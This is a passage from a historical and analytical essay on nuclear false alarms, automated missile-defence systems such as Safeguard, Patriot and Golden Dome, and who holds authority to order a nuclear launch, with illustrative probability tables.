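By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alert also reached the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Harold Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces increased their alert. He was better placed to know, but he was also trying to reassure the president. His denial is a little surprising because SAC had standing instructions to alert the crews on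 any sign of attack.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that software for testing the computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular display. It calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and that it might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD's earlier request for a separate computer for such tests had failed for lack of money.

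Harold Brown told Carter that a recurrence was no longer possible, because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. In March 1980 test data went out as real twice in two days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a radar's computer misidentified a simulated target as real on 5 March, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position after receiving a mistaken instruction. Both times a general was watching the test and the staff recognised the error immediately. They had also told all the users about the second test 72 hours in advance. The new precautions prevented anyone from acting on the test data, though they did not keep it out of the live system.

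### A faulty chip downstream of the sensors, 1980

The next failure occurred in the step after NORAD's analysis, in a small computer that turned the results into messages for the other command posts. The computer tested the lines to those posts by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

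The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody acted on it, though NORAD began to investigate. The much longer alarm on 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Its timeline combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Harold Brown sent to Carter that week, and a NORAD paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

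| Minutes | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| Soon after | The display clears, and the crews stop the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference, and its display then shows 220 missiles that have already landed |
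| 24 | The Pentagon raises this to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The staff had three reasons to disbelieve the displays. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers, which pointed to a fault in transmission. If the chip had sent every command post the same plausible figures, the staff's only reason for doubt would have been the lack of satellite or radar detections.

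NORAD could not see the fault because its own display received the data by another route. Its staff had no way of knowing what its messages to the other command centres contained, so they could tell SAC that there was no attack but not why SAC's screens showed one.

The alarm also lasted well after everyone had stopped believing it. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to the higher level to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, but calling that conference triggered further alert measures. The Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

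On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement as before to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews started their engines again. A program meant to catch a repeat of the error failed to stop it. This time the Pentagon ended its conference within minutes, though SAC stayed on alert until the seventeenth minute. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, lists this as a fifth threat assessment conference. That is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the incident, says that it stayed below that level.

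Harold Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". NORAD changed the format of the test message to remove the missile numbers and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC changed its instructions so that it would normally alert the crews only if NORAD reported at least medium confidence in its system or if SAC's own direct data showed an attack. This made a repeat less likely but used up some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape.

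### Brzezinski's night call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski. In Gates's version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again with the news that no other sensors had picked up an attack.

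The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates Odom's call to Brzezinski to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), an arms-control advocate, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November. The hour fits June better, and the reported figure of 2,200 missiles is the kind of number the faulty chip produced, although the reported 250 is not. But after the June alarm, Odom wrote to Brzezinski that he had "monitored the call last night" and found it eerie, which would be a strange thing to tell him if Odom had woken him three times during the alarm.

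Odom's memo about the October 1979 alarm also shows that he could join such a conference without waking Brzezinski, his superior. He told Brzezinski that "we could have put you and the President on the line instantly", with only uncertain data to go on. Gates's story may combine several alarms, and these documents do not establish that Brzezinski came within a minute of calling the president.

### Sunlight on high clouds, 1983

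The sensors kept working during the American failures of 1979 and 1980, so staff could check the displays against them. In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the sensor itself was wrong. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the satellite warning bunker shortly after midnight when a siren sounded and the system reported an American missile launch. Four more reports followed.

Forden and colleagues reconstructed the probable cause from the positions of the satellite and the sun. Cosmos 1382 was nearly 32,000 kilometres up and viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, just over the edge of the earth. The designers had chosen this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb more of the sunlight reflected from below. But at that moment the satellite, the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over the base, above most of the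 absorbing air, could have reflected a bright flash of infrared sunlight into the sensor. As different clouds caught the light, the system would have counted more launches. They call this explanation a guess, but it fits the Soviet Union's apparent decision the following year to assign another satellite to watch the same bases from a very different angle.

Petrov reasoned that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He took no action, and no public evidence shows that any Soviet forces went on alert. Investigators later questioned his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for the faults of a system that had gone into service too soon.

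The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often credit him with doing so. His job was to judge the satellites' warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. If he had confirmed the attack, the main warning centre and the General Staff would still have had to believe him, and the ground radars would have shown nothing when the missiles should have come into view. The General Staff may already have known about the warning, since by Petrov's account people there were telephoning him for information. But relations with the United States were very tense that autumn, and nobody knows how leaders who already feared a surprise attack would have responded to a false confirmation.

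Petrov's judgement was sound, but it depended on the system reporting only a few false launches. If the clouds had produced several hundred, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack. It would also have misled him if the United States had opened a war with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's leaders.

### An unfamiliar rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars correctly tracked a real rocket, but identifying it was difficult. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large four-stage research rocket from Andøya, off the coast of northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It flew higher than earlier rockets from that site, and to the radar crews its first minutes resembled the flight of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single such missile could have begun a decapitation strike, with its warhead exploding high above Russia to blind the radars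 before the main attack.

In December, Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The warning went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for communicating with his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes the rocket's path showed that it was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

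Some analysts think Yeltsin exaggerated the danger at a time when the war in Chechnya was going badly for him. Activating the briefcase connected him with his advisers but did not by itself order or prepare a launch. Relations with the United States were also good, so a surprise attack would have seemed very unlikely. But a second sensor could not have identified the rocket. An infrared satellite in the right place would only have confirmed the launch. Better notification would have prevented the alarm with very little effort.

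### Whether the checks worked or luck did

Harold Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring overall and told Carter that the system corrects errors "before they cascade in a dangerous way". After the June alarms, Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because the staff had judged the false data correctly and only they could order any action. The American record supports this view well. In November 1979, contradictory evidence was available within about a minute. The staff could reverse every step they took, and no alarm led to a missile attack conference.

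Others have been less reassured. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and an official said in GAO testimony in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the outcome could have been worse if the false warnings had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thinks officials learned slowly because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape for problems in the design of the whole system.

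Sagan's coincidence nearly happened in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands about ten weeks before the chip first failed. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, the president's airborne command post began to roll, and it took five minutes to establish that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. If the chip had failed that night, the staff would have seen hundreds of false missiles on one display and real launches on another. They could not have identified the false alarm as they did in June, by confirming that the sensors had detected nothing.

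Counting the alarms that ended safely cannot settle the argument. Four threat assessment conferences ended safely in the eighteen months to June 1980, but four cases are too few to show how low the risk was, and none happened during a crisis like that of 1962. Even if each conference had carried a 50 per cent chance of disaster, which is far higher than anyone believes, all four would have ended safely about one time in sixteen.

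How the staff detected each error is better evidence. In November 1979 and June 1980, American staff checked the warnings against separate sensors, which engineers had connected directly to several command posts for that purpose. In 1983 Petrov had no second sensor that could confirm or rule out an attack in time, and he was lucky that the false attack looked so implausible. The American outcomes were mostly due to the checks, while luck played a larger part in the Soviet one.

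A system that produces many false alarms may also fail when an attack is real. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after the staff had decided that the data of 3 June were false. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with a burst of stray data, and left the question open. Harold Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real alarm to be ignored.

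## Automated interception of missiles and aircraft

A duty officer who doubts a warning can often wait a few minutes for another radar to confirm it, but an air-defence crew may have only seconds before the target arrives. This makes interception a natural job for a computer. Mistakes also seem less serious than in a nuclear launch, which could start a war, because an interceptor fired in error is usually just wasted.

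A short formula shows how much depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, k the chance that an interceptor would destroy it, L the loss if it gets through, and C the cost of firing at something harmless. On average, firing does more good than harm when

p × k × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C ÷ (C + k × L)

Suppose that a warhead would do a thousand times as much damage as a wasted interceptor costs, and that interceptors work half the time. Firing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the target is a real warhead exceeds 0.2 per cent, even if the computer is wrong hundreds of times for every time it is right. But if the target might be an airliner, and shooting it down would be as bad as letting an attack through, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on what else the target might be.

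### Safeguard: one release for a hundred interceptors

Safeguard defended the Minuteman missile silos in North Dakota. It entered service in September 1975 as the first ballistic missile defence in the western world, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. It had 30 Spartan interceptors to intercept warheads above the atmosphere and 70 short-range Sprints to intercept any that got past. Both types carried nuclear warheads because an interceptor of that period was unlikely to hit an incoming warhead directly.

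Bell Laboratories designed the system and later wrote a history of the project. *Chapter 11. Data Processing System* explains that computers did all the calculations needed to identify and track the threat, decide where to meet it, and launch and guide the interceptors. A large radar first searched for missiles at long range and passed their tracks to a second radar near the interceptors. After each pulse, the computer compared the target's measured position with the predicted one, corrected its estimate of the target's speed and direction, and used the result to aim the next pulse. It had to send the radar new commands every few milliseconds, according to *Chapter 4. Safeguard System*, so no human operator could have taken its place.

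The next task was discrimination, which meant separating the warheads from other objects the radars would see, such as discarded fuel tanks and their fragments. The computer ranked the objects by the estimated probability that each was a warhead, then assigned an interceptor and chose a meeting point. The interceptors' own warheads complicated this choice, because an explosion in the wrong place could destroy other interceptors, blind the radars or damage Minuteman missiles leaving their silos. *Chapter 5. Safeguard System Evaluation* describes how Bell simulated these decisions. The simulation assessed each interception by estimating how far the interceptor missed by and whether its explosion would still have been lethal at that distance.

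In a test in December 1970, a Sprint reached a chosen point in the atmosphere about ten seconds after launch, according to another article in the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. In the previous attempt, a premature launch signal had made the radar point its beams in the wrong direction, and the safety system destroyed the missile after 0.872 seconds.

No president could have approved each of these shots, so Safeguard's designers asked for one approval before the shooting began. According to *Chapter 12. Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, after the president authorised the use of nuclear weapons, officers under Cheyenne Mountain would enter a code to release the system's interceptors. The missile defence centre there would then send another coded message to North Dakota, which would turn a switch in each interceptor's cell to connect the firing circuits. This had to happen faster than in any weapon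 the government's nuclear safety committee had previously reviewed.

The system had to wait for a person only at the release step. Bell's engineers described man as "a controller rather than an operator". After releasing the weapons, the commander could hold fire on a particular target, break off an engagement, force an interception or withdraw the release. People were therefore in the loop for weapons release but only on the loop for each shot, which they could override but did not have to approve.

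The arrangement could work because the Sprints would meet the warheads only in the last minute or so of a thirty-minute flight. The president might therefore have had many minutes to release the Sprints, but would have had to release the Spartans earlier. A missile launched from a submarine would have left less time to release either interceptor. The president would also have been approving shots before the computer had chosen the targets.

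Each wasted Safeguard interceptor could have meant a nuclear explosion over North Dakota or Canada. That is a good reason for requiring the president's approval, even for a purely defensive weapon. The supply of interceptors was also small, and an attacker could have tried to exhaust it with decoys.

Nobody found out how well the computers would have handled a real attack. The test range in the Pacific could not supply enough targets at once, had no copy of the long-range radar and could not reproduce the effects of nuclear explosions. Bell's engineers used simulations to fill these gaps and wrote 735,000 instructions of real-time software for the system and its exercises. On 2 October 1975, within days of the system becoming fully operational, Congress voted to shut it down, according to nuclearabms.info, a website about the history of American missile defence.

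### Boost-phase defence and the president's role

President Reagan proposed a much more ambitious defence in March 1983. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored orbital weapons that could destroy missiles in their *boost phase*, while their engines were still burning. A missile in this phase is large, fragile and easy to see. Destroying it also destroys all its warheads, about ten on a large missile, before it can release them among decoys.

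The Eastport Study Group, a panel of computing experts advising the programme, explained in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that the boost phase lasts only a few minutes. The large Soviet missiles of the time burned for about five minutes and solid-fuelled ones for less, and the panel expected that the Soviet Union might build faster-burning rockets in response. In Blair's timeline of the present American warning process, the president first receives a briefing at about the ninth minute. By then the engines would have stopped and the warheads could already be separating.

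In April 1984, officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that computers would have to make the first decisions to fire. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he had not. Senator Joseph Biden pressed the officials on whether a computer error could provoke the Soviet Union to launch.

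A president could have armed the system in advance during a crisis, much as with Safeguard, but to protect against a surprise attack it would have had to be armed at all times. The Eastport panel thought a purely defensive force might need less human control than offensive weapons, and noted that the proposed orbital weapons could not damage anything on the ground. Biden's worry was still reasonable, because a mistaken shot might have destroyed a satellite launcher or a missile on a test flight, and the Soviet government might have taken it for the start of an attack.

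Most weapons in orbit would also be too far away to fire at missiles during the boost phase. A weapon in low orbit with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the earth's surface, so only one in forty would be in range if all the missiles came from one small area. The panel estimated that about a tenth would be in range if the missiles were spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres.

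### Parnas and the replies to him

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from the panel in 1985. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported his argument that nobody could ever program the battle-management computers reliably. Parnas was a consultant to the Navy's research office and did not object to military work in general. He explained his reasons for resigning in short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), and wrote that those reasons did not rest on political or policy judgements.

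His argument began with the difference between software and most other engineering. An engineer can test a bridge under a few loads and be fairly confident about the loads in between, because a small change in load usually has a small effect. In software, a single wrong digit can change the whole result, and a large program has too many possible states to test. People come to trust large programs mainly by using them and correcting the errors that appear. A missile defence would get its first realistic trial in a nuclear war, which would probably end before anyone could correct an error.

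Parnas also pointed out that the programmers would have to guess how Soviet missiles and decoys would behave and which sensors and computers would survive, and that the enemy would try to prove those guesses wrong. He argued that the United States could never trust the system enough to give up its own nuclear missiles, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, Herbert Lin's December 1985 article in Scientific American, likewise concluded that reliable software for this purpose might be impossible.

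The remaining members of the Eastport panel agreed that there could never be a full-scale test and that software was running into firm limits of complexity. They also judged that the designs they had seen from contractors were probably impossible to build, because the contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later. But they thought that central coordination was the problem and that a different design could avoid it.

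The panel's alternative divided the satellites into small "battle groups" that could act independently. Within a group, sensors might exchange detailed measurements every hundredth of a second. Each group would send a summary to higher commanders about once a second, since missiles move slowly compared with radio signals and distant events are less urgent. Only the authority to fire and the overall picture of the attack would remain central. In the panel's preliminary simulations, weapons that chose their own boost-phase targets needed only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones.

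The Air Force had faced a similar choice with SAGE and preferred to coordinate its weapons from large centres. The panel preferred to buy the extra weapons, because a saving of 20 per cent was worth little if it required software that did not work. Local control would also cope better with the loss of a satellite. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* made the same case for many small computers and accused critics of assuming that one large program would run the whole defence.

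Decentralisation would not have required giving up human control. The panel argued that permission to fire could be as difficult to obtain for one group as for the whole system, and that leaders could choose to arm only some groups. This answered the fear that independent satellites would fire on their own authority, but it did not give the president more time during the boost phase.

The panel's answer to Parnas on testing is less convincing. It argued that if each group works independently, engineers can test one and infer how the whole system will perform. But this requires the groups to fail independently too. Suppose there are ten groups and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if they all run the same faulty program, it is 10 per cent. The panel recommended using different suppliers, which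 would help with programming errors but would help less if every supplier misjudged the same Soviet decoy. The panel also admitted that testing one useful form of coordination, sharing out targets while the warheads coasted through space, would have to rely on simulation.

Parnas and Charles Seitz, a member of the panel, argued their cases in a public debate in 1985. Bowyer (2002) later used the debate as material for teaching software ethics. The government never built the system, so experience did not settle the argument.

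### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system linked its radar, computers and missiles, and could fire automatically, but it was the captain, Will Rogers, who decided to fire. According to the official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), he made that decision about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat.

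The airliner had taken off from a joint civilian and military airfield. It was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the Vincennes' crew believed it was a fighter descending towards them at high speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which hit the airliner nine miles from the ship. At 400 miles an hour, the aircraft would have taken about 80 seconds to cover that distance.

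Aegis had measured the aircraft's speed and height correctly. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that the ship's records contradicted what the crew had believed. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work this out by comparing successive height readings during a battle. They had been fighting Iranian speedboats a few minutes earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the crew had trained on Aegis for a full year, including in simulated combat, but had never experienced real combat before that day.

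The inquiry attributed the mistake largely to this stress. The Pentagon cleared the crew, withdrew an administrative censure and put much of the blame on Iran's actions. The accident is poor evidence that leaving the decision to a person makes interception safe, because a person made the wrong decision despite having several minutes and correct data available.

An automatic system would not necessarily have done better. A computer that considered only speed and height might not have fired, but one that gave more weight to the airfield and the unanswered radio warnings might have fired sooner. The crew lacked a clear display of the one fact that contradicted their fears, and no one had the job of checking it.

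### Patriot, 1991 and 2003

Patriot, a mobile American missile system, has missed a real attack and fired at friendly aircraft. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The Register (2004) attributes the failure to a software problem. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but the value it stored for one tenth was about 0.000000095 seconds too small. After the system had run continuously for 100 hours, the count had reached 3.6 million tenths and the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

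Patriot's designers had not expected crews to run it for so long without restarting it. This was the kind of error Parnas had in mind, because it emerged only in wartime use. Engineers had already found it and corrected the program, but the new version reached Dhahran a day too late. A war fought with nuclear missiles would hardly have given them time to correct the program at all.

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, but they also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three airmen. Friendly aircraft accounted for two of the eleven engagements, an 18 per cent rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed the radar.

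John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone stops it. The two shootings show how each mode can go wrong.

In March 2003 the computer of a Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet, which was returning to base, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen. They had little time to question it, since a missile flying at 800 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 25 seconds. But the classification should have looked improbable, because aircraft usually carry such missiles and the Iraqi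 air force was not flying.

The British inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had known more about what was happening around them. It listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. The word here referred to the battery's lack of a proper connection to its headquarters and other units, not to whether a person approved the shot.

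In the second shooting, on 2 April, Patriot's radars produced a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The battery received an order to make its launchers ready, which was a precaution and did not authorise it to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software and that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly", as SpaceNews reported. It also warned that a battery "can be very much alone", as quoted by MIT Technology Review, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control. An Army briefing in July 2003 had already advised crews to run Patriot manually and avoid isolated batteries, according to Government Executive's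 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In earlier exercises, crews had been able to positively identify too few aircraft.

Requiring human approval could have prevented the April accident, but it did not prevent the one in March. The Tornado's crew died because the person approving the shot had almost no information except what the computer supplied. A second source of information, such as a working link to the headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were, would probably have helped more than another approval step. The manufacturer, Raytheon, maintained that Patriot had performed as designed. If so, repairing faulty equipment would not have been enough, and the design and training also had to change.

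### Golden Dome

The United States returned to the idea of weapons in orbit in January 2025, when President Trump ordered the missile defence now called Golden Dome. It may need thousands of orbiting interceptors for the same reason as in 1985: most of them will be over the wrong part of the earth when an attack begins. None of the interceptors existed when Scoles described the plans in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* in the summer of 2026.

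Keeping a person in the decision makes this problem worse, because the interceptor has to wait while the person decides. The table shows how far an interceptor could travel before the missile's engines stopped, and roughly how many interceptors would have to be in orbit to keep one within that distance of a launch site. The calculations use a detection time of one minute and an average interceptor speed of four kilometres a second.

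| Time for a human decision | Range, five-minute boost | Number in orbit | Range, three-minute boost | Number in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 960 km | 180 | 480 km | 700 |
| 30 seconds | 840 km | 230 | 360 km | 1,250 |
| 1 minute | 720 km | 310 | 240 km | 2,800 |
| 2 minutes | 480 km | 700 | 0 km | Impossible |

These rough figures leave out the interceptors' altitude and acceleration, and they allow for one shot. Ten missiles launched together from the same place would require about ten times as many interceptors. If the boost phase lasts three minutes, giving someone a minute to decide quadruples the number of interceptors needed. Designers who want to keep the cost down therefore have a strong reason to remove that minute.

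General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said on 14 September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) quote these remarks in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and think there is no time for a human to decide on each shot. They support Golden Dome, but think its hardest problem is deciding which interceptor to fire at which missile, and that this has received too little attention.

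Guetlein's phrase could mean that a person approves every shot, or that someone releases the whole system once, as the president would have released Safeguard. Only a single release looks practical in the boost phase, and even that may take too long unless someone has given it beforehand. The plan is also poorly suited to decapitation, a threat that Golden Dome is supposed to meet and that the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) names in its headline. An enemy hoping to kill the leadership would want to strike without warning, while the United States still believed it was at peace and people were still approving the shots.

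Automatic fire in peacetime would have its own risks. If satellites registered sunlight as missile launches, as the Soviet ones probably did in 1983, the interceptors would fire at nothing and the main loss would be the interceptors. Misidentifying a real rocket would be more serious, because the interceptors could destroy it. Many countries launch satellites and test missiles, and some launch astronauts. A second sensor would confirm the launch, as with the Norwegian rocket of 1995, but would not show that the rocket was harmless.

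The programme's first large tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). It has at least begun with the part that the Eastport panel accused contractors of leaving until last. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders see an important role for artificial intelligence in this software. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* adds that the software could spread to American forces overseas, where it might also have to distinguish enemies from airliners and friendly aircraft, as Aegis and Patriot crews had to.

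Golden Dome may never face a real attack. Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, cites its expected price of $1 trillion, partisan disputes and its close association with Trump. If it survives, its operators will have to know at every moment how much of the decision they have handed over. This could be harder than it was for the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18, who had only two modes to keep track of.

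## Who may order a nuclear response

Governments have guarded the authority to launch nuclear missiles much more closely than the authority to fire interceptors. They have also had to make sure that someone can still order a nuclear launch if an attack kills their leaders or cuts their communications.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always fire when the proper authority orders it, and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the *always/never* problem, a term that the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* applies to the smaller nuclear states. The two demands conflict because almost any safeguard against a wrongful launch can also prevent a proper one. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one whose code never arrives. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly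 Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more strictly than conventional weapons.

Feaver also distinguished two ways of settling the conflict. Under *assertive control*, leaders keep the ability to fire for themselves, for example by holding the codes. Under *delegative control*, they give it to military commanders and trust them to follow the rules. Assertive control makes a wrongful launch less likely, while delegative control makes it more likely that the weapons will still fire if the leaders are dead.

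Vipin Narang, a political scientist, thinks this division is too rigid. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that every nuclear state gives up the ability to fire at some point, whether or not it also gives up the authority. Some do it in peacetime, some early in a crisis and some only when war is close.

### The case for a single authority

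In the United States, presidential control began as a way of stopping nuclear attacks. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote by hand on a memo that nobody was to release another bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. In July 1948 President Truman told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Two months later, the National Security Council formally left the decision to the president.

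Truman had good reason to worry, because the bombs of the time had no locks and anyone who held one could use it. Generals could also be too eager to strike. In 1957 Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He would have started a nuclear war on his own reading of Soviet intentions, a judgement most people would want an elected leader to make.

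Central authority also makes a limited response possible. A president who knows that an attack was small can order a small strike in return and hold back the rest of the arsenal. Commanders who have lost contact with Washington and one another might each fire all their weapons.

The strongest reason for keeping one person in charge may be that somebody has to be able to stop the war. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1985) imagined a limited Soviet attack, a matching American reply and a Soviet decision to end the war there. Eight steps must succeed for the war to end this way. The Soviet forces must attack as ordered, and American sensors must measure the attack correctly. American leaders must understand its purpose, their order must reach the forces, and the forces must carry it out. Soviet sensors must then measure the reply correctly, Soviet leaders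 must understand it, and their order to stand down must get through. Carter arbitrarily gave each step a 90 per cent chance of success, so the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent would require each step to succeed 98.7 per cent of the time.

The calculation supports central authority, since most of these steps need a working centre on one side or the other. It also shows how little control a centre might have. Carter noticed that American military leaders had talked about attacking the Soviet leadership, and asked who would then be left to end the war. The terminals of the hot line between the two capitals were in areas that both sides would probably bomb.

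### Killed, cut off, rushed or wrong

A system that depends on one leader is vulnerable to decapitation. American law provides a line of succession, but Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of the people on it would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Military command could instead pass to the defence secretary and then down through the senior officers. But if communications with one of them failed and later came back, there could be several "presidents" at once.

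A living president can be out of reach too. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card carrying his nuclear codes. The FBI later found the card in a hospital bin. Knight-Boyle also repeats a report that President Clinton lost his codes for months.

The president may also be wrong, and the system gives others little opportunity to say so. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called it "designed for speed and decisiveness". The Congressional Research Service explains that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and changes to the order than to a refusal.

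In 1974, during President Nixon's last days in office, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly improvised a check on the president by telling the military not to act on White House orders unless he or the secretary of state had cleared them. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, adds that Schlesinger later gave a milder account, saying he had only wanted to protect the proper chain of command.

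The war in Iran has revived the argument over who may order a nuclear response. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026), two scholars of decision-making argue that President Trump shows many of the psychological traits that could lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. When asked in January about limits on his global powers, Trump answered, "My own morality. My own mind." The legal commentary *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, published by Executive Functions, warns that these may also be the only limits on his use of nuclear weapons in Iran.

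The obvious remedy is to involve more people, but how they are involved matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that in a nuclear crisis each authorised person has a 10 per cent chance of being dead or out of reach when the country needs to respond, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch.

| Who can order a launch | Chance that nobody can give a proper order | Chance of a wrongful order |
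|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| The president and one other person together | 19% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any one of six people | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 167 |
| Any two of six people | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 67,000 |

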